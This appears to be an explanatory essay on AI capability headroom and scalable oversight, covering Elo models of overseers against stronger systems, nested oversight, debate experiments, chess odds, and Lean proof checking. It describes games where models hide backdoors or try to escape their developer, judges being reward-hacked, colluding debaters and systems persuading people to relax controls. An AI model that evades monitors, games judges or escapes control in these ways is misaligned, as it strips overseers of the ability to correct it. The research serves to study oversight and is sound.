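Chess and Go have fixed rules and small boards. Mathematics is much broader, and AI systems made major progress in it in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Another model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The Navier–Stokes proof followed in September, and hundreds of other results, including some in theoretical computer science, came in October.

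A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, came on November 20. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. The hypothesis tightly limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for estimating their number is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

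Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with Claude. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the code at ten seconds per line, eight hours a day, would take 16 years.

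Few people expected this so soon. Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous list that includes this one, by the end of the year.

The proof is strong evidence for headroom, but it was a joint effort. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Mathematicians are also checking a rival 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, a person could solve the problem without AI, and AI's advantage was speed. Speed still matters, because hundreds of mathematicians could not have produced the year's other results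 in a few months.

The search for complicated elliptic curves is a less impressive case. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is roughly the number of independent fractional solutions needed to generate all the others. According to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*, the last human advance took 18 years, whereas AI found curves of rank 30 and 31. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude broke the record within days. The new curves show that AI can search much faster than people had, but a few examples can't settle whether ranks have a limit, which is still unknown.

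### Is headroom visible only where answers can be checked?

All the clearest evidence for large headroom comes from fields with definite answers, such as games and mathematics, because wins and proofs can be checked. Kai Williams considers whether AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

A benchmark with easily checked answers can't settle how much headroom there is above human ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. That score reveals little about how well the model does work that has no answer key. If AI turns out to be much weaker at such work, the cause may be current training methods, which work best when a computer can check the answers, rather than a low limit on useful intelligence.

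Some signs of headroom appear in tasks where answers are harder to check. AI has beaten expert persuaders in written conversation and experienced managers at predicting which Kickstarter projects would raise more money. It has also roughly caught up with teams of professional forecasters, although forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened.

Human experts do worst in fields where feedback is poor, so they could be far below the ceiling there, unless those fields contain little that anyone could learn. Progress in such fields would be hard to see. Observers can judge chess players by their results, but a company that follows an AI system's ten-year strategy never finds out how its own strategy would have turned out. A lack of clear superhuman results in this kind of work is therefore only weak evidence of a low ceiling.

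## How the capability gap changes an overseer's chances

If ability can go far beyond the human level, people may have to oversee systems much more capable than they are. A wider gap makes oversight harder, but how much harder varies by task.

### Oversight as a game with ratings

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable system that tries to get past it. Each side has an Elo score specific to that game. If the overseer's score is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). The overseer's chance of winning is 50% when the scores are equal, 24% when the opponent is 200 points ahead, and 9% when it is 400 points ahead.

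These scores measure skill at one game, whereas the capability gap is a difference in general ability. Engels and colleagues relate the two with a line that is flat at both ends. At the low end, a player can't play the game at all, so small improvements in general ability don't raise the score. A toddler who becomes slightly more capable, for example, still can't play chess. Above a certain level of general ability, the score rises in a straight line until the player has nothing left to improve in the game.

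Researchers tested this shape on a simple counting game. Two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then reaching 6, 11 and 16. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' scores followed the predicted pattern, levelling off among models that had found the winning strategy. Even a superintelligence could not play better than that, so scores cannot rise above the upper plateau.

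### What a ceiling is worth to the overseer

Suppose an overseer and an equally capable opponent would have the same score for a game. The table shows the overseer's chance of winning as the opponent becomes more capable, under three assumptions about how much the extra capability helps.

| Gap in general ability | Every point of ability adds a point to the opponent's score | Every point adds half a point | Every point adds a point, up to a ceiling 200 above the overseer |
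|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | 36% | 24% |
| 400 | 9% | 24% | 24% |
| 800 | 1% | 9% | 24% |
| 1,600 | 0.01% | 1% | 24% |

The overseer's chances shrink towards zero as the system becomes more capable, unless useful intelligence has a ceiling, in which case they stop falling at 24%. But at a gap of 400, a low ceiling and a shallow slope give the same result, so we couldn't tell them apart from an experiment at that gap alone.

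A ceiling on the opponent's score helps the overseer much more if it is low. An overseer with a 24% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row less than once in a million attempts. If the opponent's ceiling were 400 points below the overseer's score, the overseer would win 91% of games. Overseers have ceilings too, and if the best possible overseer scored 200 points less than the best possible opponent, replacing people with more capable AI overseers could never raise the chance of beating that opponent above 24%.

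### Four games between language models

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games that resemble parts of oversight.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group by discussion and voting | Both sides improve, the overseers faster |
| Debate | Pick the correct answer after two models argue for opposite ones | The judge improves, the debaters hardly change |
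| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a short program | Both sides improve, the attacker faster |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping its developer in a simulated story | The overseer improves, the AI hardly changes |

Each model played both roles against the other models and received a separate score for each role in each game. A program chose the scores that made the observed wins and losses most likely. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They fitted a line to each set of scores, adding a plateau at either end only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

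The results differ between games partly because of how the games are designed. In Debate, two copies of the same model argue opposite sides, so greater skill at arguing helps both the true side and the false one. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers wrote more programs that worked as intended, but the overseer caught the working ones just as often. Attackers can't keep improving this way once nearly all their programs work, so their steep line may be close to levelling off, though the data don't show this.

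The models' ratings ranged only from 1103 to 1377, a span of 274 points, so any statement about a gap of 400 is an extrapolation. The experiments could easily have missed a plateau just outside that range.

### Chains of overseers

People could oversee a much more capable system in steps. They would start with a system slightly more capable than themselves and, once they trusted it, use it to oversee a slightly more capable one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

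Adding levels shrinks the gap at each one but also adds games that the overseer could lose. Which effect is larger depends on the overseer's head start, the number of points by which its score exceeds that of an equally capable opponent. If both sides gain one point for each point of general ability, the overall chance of success is (1 + 10^((D/n − S)/400))^(−n), where D is the total gap, S is the head start and n is the number of levels. For a gap of 1,200 points, the formula gives the following results.

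| Overseer's head start | 1 level | 3 levels | 6 levels | 12 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.02% | Below 0.01% |
| 400 points | 1% | 12.5% | 19% | 14% |
| 800 points | 9% | 75% | 83% | 81% |

A chain can therefore multiply a good overseer's chances many times over, but it doesn't help when the game gives the overseer no advantage. Dividing the gap then only adds chances to fail, because each new overseer faces an opponent that is stronger at the game. When the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of levels is about one for every 174 points of the gap.

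Engels and colleagues use the fitted lines and the best number of levels for each game to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed at a total gap of 400 points. The estimated rates are 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and they fall further as the gap grows. The estimates assume that neither side reaches a plateau. If the opponent did, the overseer would do better at large gaps than these estimates suggest.

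The overseer's 51.7% success rate in Debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. A player who acted at random in the other games would almost never win, so the raw success rates overstate how much safer Debate is. Oddly, the escaping AI's score in Wargames hardly rose with its ability. The capability gap therefore probably explains little of the overseer's 91% failure rate there, and the game may favour the escaping side from the start.

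Even a high success rate may not be enough if the contest recurs. Suppose each round of oversight fails with probability p, and one failure means permanent loss of control. The chance of still being in control after k rounds is (1 − p)^k. That chance drops below half after 69 rounds if p is 1%, and after seven rounds if p is 10%.

### What the games leave out

No humans acted as overseers. The models misbehaved because a prompt told them to, and a model that plays an escaping AI in a story may be much better or worse at actually escaping. The backdoors only had to get past automated tests and an AI reviewer, and many would have been obvious to a human programmer. Real attacks can be spread across many files. These simplifications make it hard to tell whether the estimates are too high or too low.

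For nested oversight, the most doubtful assumption is that the levels succeed or fail independently. If people wrongly trust the system at one level, it becomes the overseer at the next, where it may let other failures through. Systems from the same developer may also share blind spots, so that an error missed at one level is missed at every later level too. But if the same conditions make every level succeed, multiplying the levels' separate chances of success underestimates the overall chance. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, so their results can't show which effect is larger.

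The model also reduces each system to a single number for general ability. Two systems with the same rating could differ greatly in how well they check code. Chatbot Arena voters may also reward pleasant answers as well as intelligent ones.

### Weaker judges and stronger models

Later experiments suggest that the size of the gap is a poor guide to whether a judge can benefit from help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a weaker model judge whether a stronger model's solution to a programming or logic problem was correct. In one version, the judge received only the stronger model's defence of its own solution. In another, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic, stating whether it agreed and why. The researchers scored judges on how well they identified both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approved everything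 scored badly.

| Stronger model | Judge | Problems each solved alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

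Gemini 3 Flash, the judge furthest behind its partner, gained as much as Qwen3.5-35B, which was nearly level with its partner. The gpt-oss pair had almost the same gap as the larger Qwen pair but gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This is a promising hypothesis, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a rule. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

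Judging a stronger model is harder when that model trains against the judge, because it may learn to win approval for wrong answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems using only a weaker model's verdicts as rewards. The judge became steadily less reliable, and the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the researchers also trained the model as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

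Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. It became unreliable faster, but when the model could reply to the critic, the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the normal judge had been without a reply. The researchers also had to limit the length of critiques, because otherwise the critic learned to win almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. They warn that their judge and model had similar designs and training, so a person overseeing a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways.

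In at least one study, debate helped people but not a weak AI judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, choosing participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for the wrong answer, did not help. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

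An accuracy of 57.6% is a real improvement but not far above guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave an accuracy of 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also found that the most confident people were right 75% of the time. An overseer could therefore act on confident judgements and investigate the rest, although only 28% of judgements were that confident.

The weakest judges may do better when advisers cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3 points on average but lowered stronger judges' accuracy by about three. The result comes from one pair of advisers, and a second pair showed no clear effect of judge ability.

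More reasoning may also make up for lower ability. *ReplayRCA* (2026) compared five AI supervisors that could interrupt another AI agent while it worked. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model, improved results by 27.5 points after a deduction for interruptions, statistically tied with the top supervisor's 29.1. These two supervisors also reasoned the most, writing about 8,700 and 5,900 tokens at each check, compared with about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Five supervisors are too few to show that the extra reasoning caused the better results.

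Even capable judges can miss many errors. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether AI judges could find errors that researchers had planted in the work of AI research agents. The best judge found 54.5% of the errors in the agents' use of tools and 47.5% of those in their final reports. Most smaller open models did poorly. Judges had particular trouble telling whether the evidence supported a claim, which is often what an overseer most needs to know.

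A weaker overseer may be able to give criticism instead of verdicts. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticised a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model used its own knowledge to revise them. The revised answers were better, and training on them improved the stronger model. This works as long as the criticism doesn't mislead the stronger model and that model is trying to improve its answers.

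*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) measured how much of a strong model's ability survives when all its training labels come from a weak one. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger model with Anthropic's production systems, it gave no significant improvement. The experiment shows that a weak teacher's mistakes need not hold a stronger student back, but methods that work on small models may fail on larger production models.

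### Chess at material odds

Chess has a long record of odds games, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces to compensate the weaker player. This handicap works like the overseer's head start in the model of nested oversight, and because chess players have ratings, we can estimate its value in rating points.

*GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024) gives results for a grandmaster rated about 2485 against versions of the program Leela Chess Zero. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports fast matches played by Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes slow games against 17 people with an average rating of 2166. A draw counts as half a point.

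| Piece missing from the program's side | Human side | Human's starting time | Human's share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Benjamin | 10 minutes | 94% |
| Rook | Benjamin | 10 minutes | 28% |
| Knight | Benjamin | 10 minutes | 10% |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes | 32% |
| Knight | Nakamura | 3 minutes | 12.5% |
| Rook | Jerusalem players | 90 minutes | 29% |

According to Leela Chess Zero's estimates from the slow games, a player rated about 2400 would break even against the program if it started without a rook, and one rated about 2600 would break even if it started without a knight. If the program would otherwise play at about 3600, a rook is worth roughly 1,200 rating points and a knight roughly 1,000. These figures are rough because human and computer ratings come from separate lists and the program was playing quickly. Without a handicap, a player 1,200 points behind would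 expect to score only 0.1%, so a structural advantage can offset a very large difference in skill.

Extra time also helps the weaker side. Leela's results at rook odds were about 600 points better in three-minute games than in 90-minute ones, so the extra thinking time helped the human players about half as much as the rook did. Benjamin scored 10% at knight odds with ten minutes per game. When he had an hour, he led 4–3 with one game left, according to a post by Kaufman that Blass (2025) quotes in the same forum discussion. Seven games is a tiny sample, but the change is in the expected direction. An overseer who has to approve actions within seconds may similarly lose much of the benefit of a good position.

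The person also needs enough skill to use the advantage. Nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which the program gave up its queen and the human only a knight. Titled players tried for days, but only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, beat it overall, by 20 points to 14. A perfect player would win every such game, so the program depends on human mistakes. Its practical limit therefore depends partly on its opponents, which complicates the idea that each game has a fixed ceiling.

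The value of a handicap also depends on how well the program plays from behind. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, has a rating of about 1100 but won around half of his games against the program Stockfish when it started without its two bishops. A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong objects that Stockfish plays as if its opponent will reply perfectly, so it misses most of its chances to set problems for a weaker player. Leela's odds versions play as if their opponents are strong but imperfect. Leela Chess Zero puts the break-even rating against its program without two knights, a similar handicap, at about 2000. The two tests used different rating systems and few games, but the gap of about 900 points suggests that an advantage that is enough against one system may be far too small against another that was trained to overcome it.

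### Where the chess comparison fails

The rules of chess guarantee a handicap such as a missing rook, whereas a system under oversight may be able to persuade people to relax their controls. Chess players also see the whole board and know that they are in a contest, while an overseer may see only part of what a system does and may not know that anything is wrong. Nakamura could lose a dozen games and try again the next day, but some failures of oversight could be irreversible.

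Other differences favour the overseer. The rules of chess forbid players to use a computer, but an overseer can ask another AI system for help. An overseer may also be able to pause a system, run it many times on the same problem or restore an earlier version, like letting Benjamin take back a move whenever he discovered a mistake. And a chess program always tries to win, while an AI system may not be trying to defeat its overseer. In that case, the overseer has to catch honest mistakes. A more capable system may make fewer of these, though they may be harder to notice.

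## Checking work that the overseer could not have produced

Greater ability helps a system win at chess or hide a backdoor from a reviewer, but it doesn't help the system pass off a wrong answer if the overseer demands a certificate that only correct answers have. This lets an overseer check work far beyond their own ability.

### Answers that are easy to check

Suppose an AI system reports that 8,633 is not a prime number. Someone checking this alone might have to try dividing it by 24 smaller primes. If the system adds that 8,633 = 89 × 97, one multiplication is enough. The 896-bit number that Stephen Weis factored with Claude has 270 digits, and a laptop can check its factors almost instantly. A prime has no such factors, so nobody, however intelligent, can make a prime pass this check.

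Short certificates are often known for only one answer to a yes-or-no question. In 3-SAT, an overseer can confirm that a formula has a solution by checking a proposed list of variable values against each clause once. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every formula without a solution, and most theorists think there isn't one. In 2016, a computer-generated proof that one formula has no solution filled 200 terabytes.

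Many claims about safety are claims that something does not exist, and an overseer will usually find these harder to check than claims that something does. One input that crashes a program proves that the program has a fault, but proving that no input crashes it requires trying them all or finding a general argument. Similarly, a delivery firm can check in seconds that a route is 480 km long, but not that every other route is longer.

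### Interactive proofs

Asking questions can sometimes replace a long certificate. Suppose a colour-blind overseer holds two balls that look the same to them, and an AI system claims that one is red and the other green. The overseer hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The system must then state whether the overseer swapped them. If the colours differ, it will always be right. If they don't, it can only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million. Intelligence doesn't help it guess the result of a fair coin toss, provided that it can't watch the overseer's hands.

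Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. Around 1990 they showed that interactive proofs can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and is probably much larger. The overseer needs only polynomial time and some coin tosses, but the system answering the questions may need an enormous amount of computation.

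An interactive proof turns a calculation into algebra, which the overseer tests at random points. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the proof no longer works if the calculation can use a black box. It also reports a new result that, with some black boxes, interactive proofs can't even settle every problem that a quantum computer solves quickly. Human judgement is a black box in this sense, because nobody has a formula for it. Interactive proofs are therefore best suited to questions that people can define exactly.

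### Debate between two systems

Debate replaces the algebra with a second AI system that looks for the weak point in the first one's answer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two systems take turns making short statements, and that a judge then decide which gave the most true and useful information. They observed that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer if both debaters play optimally. A judge who only checks one system's certificates can only handle problems in NP.

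One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose a debater, Alice, claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. Her opponent, Bob, can expose the lie in four rounds.

1. Alice has to split her total. She claims four primes from 1 to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second claim.
2. Alice claims two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the first claim.
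3. Alice claims one prime in 9–10 and one in 11–12. Bob challenges the first claim.
4. Alice claims that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 = 3 × 3, and Bob wins.

If Alice's total is false, at least one of the parts she splits it into must be false too, however she splits it. Each round halves the range, so a dispute over the number of primes below a trillion would take about 40 rounds, and the judge would test only one number for primality. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem that such debates can decide, the judge needs to read only a few bits of the transcript, and that number grows logarithmically with the problem's size.

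These results depend on several assumptions.

- Both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power.
- The debaters really are opponents. Two systems that colluded could agree on a false answer.
- The judge gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues worry that people may cling to what they already believe, even after hearing a good argument against it.
- The evidence is genuine. A debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody can show the judge the coin.

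Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and leave their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, to be tested by experiment. In a small test, a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one false answer in advance. An overseer should therefore make a system state its exact claim before questioning begins.

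### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob knows she is wrong, because a quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But to win the debate, he has to point to the range that contains the factor, which would mean factoring x. He can only guess, and if he guesses wrong, Alice's claim about that range is true and she wins.

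Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. An honest expert who says "there is a mistake somewhere, but I can't tell you where" looks much like a dishonest one who wants to discredit a sound argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that the problem arose unplanned in earlier experiments by Beth Barnes. One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check, but then the debate can no longer skip most of the argument, which is its main advantage.

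Their own solution changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. He only estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and argues that it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and in the last round a person judges the remaining claim directly. Alice gains points in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she was right about its direction, and loses points if she was wrong.

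In the example, Bob can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the factor. Suppose Alice picks a range at random and argues that 10% is too high. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1 points. The other time she is wrong and loses 0.9 points, so on average she gains nothing. To gain points on average, she would have to know where the factor is, which she doesn't.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this game. First, an honest prover can always earn a minimum reward if it can answer all the smaller claims and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion is at most ρ times as likely to be wrong as the smaller claim most likely to be wrong. In their example, the prover claims that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority,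 so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100, because an error in any step invalidates it.

Second, for every dishonest prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's reward low, even if the argument is unstable and its flaw is impossible to find. This estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. The game errs on the side of caution by rejecting true claims that have only unstable arguments for them.

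The guarantee's bound on the estimator's extra work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims per round. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it, because its construction needs the true answers. We would need experiments to learn whether ordinary training would find such an estimator.

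Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The acknowledgements thank Lean, the proof-checking software, for rejecting one author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that in future, software could check mathematical claims and debate could handle claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

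### What Lean settled about the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026 shows how such software can help an overseer. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote proofs of the refutation in Lean. OpenAI also asked three complexity theorists, including the two who proposed the hypothesis, to examine the result. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the first version the theorists received was unreadable, and a team spent ten days rewriting it.

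Lean can't tell whether the theorem in the file is the one that people care about. This left several questions for readers.

| Question | Answer by late November |
|---|---|
| Does each step follow? | Yes. Lean accepted both companies' proofs. |
| Does OpenAI's formal theorem match its paper? | Not exactly. The formal version proves a slightly slower running time, which still refutes ETH. |
| Does Anthropic's formal theorem match its paper? | AI models made the comparison. |
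| Do the results hold for an ordinary computer as well as the theoretical machine in the Lean files? | Yes, according to further checks by Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher. |
| Is the formal definition of ETH the usual one? | Only a reader can judge. Toledo writes that this "remains a reading, not a theorem". |

Szeider read OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the slower running time. Other researchers looked for simpler proofs. Computational Complexity mentions two that appeared within days, by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. A short proof that people can follow is a good check on both the meaning of a theorem and its truth.

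The question about ordinary computers arose partly because running times are awkward to formalise. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a program that compares strings of bits and combines the results. Anyone in the field can see that it runs in polynomial time, but proving this in Lean for a theoretical machine is very complicated.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

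A small slip can change what a formal statement means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. This version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement fails when all three are zero, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept a disproof of this version, and a careless reader might conclude that Fermat was wrong.

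Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code did, but someone who sees "checked in Lean" may wrongly assume that the check covers everything in the paper.

People can check a short statement however long its proof is. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state using Lean's standard library, although the proof has 17 million lines. sunshowers (2026) explains in *When science communicators spread misinformation* that formal systems separate the validity of a result from anyone's understanding of it. But some statements are long. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond the standard library. A mistake in any of those definitions could change what the statement means.

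In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully into Lean, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is even harder than the halting problem. They also find that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't follow its written proof. This is a good reason not to treat a Lean check as a check of the written argument. But if a theorem's formal statement is right, Lean has still checked a valid proof of it, so the mismatch is no reason to doubt the theorem.

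The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026, Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's core. A slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report. If a capable system can search for a proof that both checkers wrongly accept, using two gives less protection than you would expect from their separate error rates.

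The remedy was to prove a checker correct. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes building such a checker, which mathematicians then used to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

Proof checking could be useful well beyond mathematics. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI assistants could prove the security of a much wider range of software, which would protect against human attackers as well as AI systems. But here too, the formal requirements may not capture what the overseer meant. Suppose an overseer asks for a program that sorts a list and requires that the output be in order, but forgets to require that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets the stated requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does.

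### Where certificates run out

Some good plans, such as a queen sacrifice in chess, have no short justification. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 600 trillion ways to play the next ten moves, five by each side. A proof that the sacrifice wins needs only one answer to each of the opponent's moves, but it must still cover about 24 million lines of play.

Debate can help with such plans when the rules are fixed. Irving and colleagues point out that a novice can judge a Go move by watching two strong programs play the game to the end. But a board of directors can't settle a dispute over a ten-year strategy this way, because neither debater can show how a competitor will respond in year six. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and can show that it is justified. The board would then at least learn that the question has no reliable answer.

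Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies work, because they think the world is too unpredictable. If they are right, a board loses little by rejecting every plan that lacks a short justification. If they are wrong, the board has to choose between trusting a plan it can't check and giving up a real advantage.

Research taste, the ability to pick problems and approaches that will turn out well, is also hard to certify. An overseer can check a finished proof, but not whether the same effort would have achieved more on another problem. A track record helps, but it builds up slowly. Suppose 20% of an ordinary researcher's projects succeed, compared with 30% for one with better taste. Telling the two apart, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other, takes about 200 projects. An AI system might finish that many small software experiments in a week, but not that many drug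 trials.

Values raise a different problem. A system might prove that, under certain assumptions, a new road would save ten lives a year and destroy a wood, but no proof can establish how much the wood is worth to the people who live near it. In the theory of debate, human judgement supplies the final answer, so if people are consistently biased, the debaters learn to satisfy the bias. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems their method doesn't solve. Debate may still help people notice consequences that matter to them.

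### Limits on the overseer's own tools

The theorems that limit AI systems also limit the programs that overseers use to check them. Under Rice's theorem, published in 1953, no program can determine, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a test could always determine whether a program will ever print "launch". To find out whether some program P stops, someone could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "launch". The new program prints the word only if P stops, so the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

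An overseer could therefore never have a test that correctly identifies harmful behaviour in every possible program. They can instead require each program to come with a proof that it follows a stated rule, and reject any program whose proof is missing or fails. This rejects some harmless programs, but it never accepts one that breaks the rule, as long as the checker is sound. In 2009, a team in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which they had designed with verification in mind. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof is about 200,000 lines long.

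Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a language model whose prompts and answers are limited in length, because someone could in principle try every prompt. In practice that would take too much computation, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. A proof that a model never gives a harmful answer would also need a formal definition of a harmful answer, which nobody has.

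In *Dual Computational Horizons* (December 2025), Ganguly combines chaos with Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that an agent can't in general work out its own prediction horizon. To be certain, the agent would have to prove that its errors stay small from every starting state. Ganguly argues that this is like the halting problem, and that an agent reasoning about itself would also run into Gödel's limits on self-verification.

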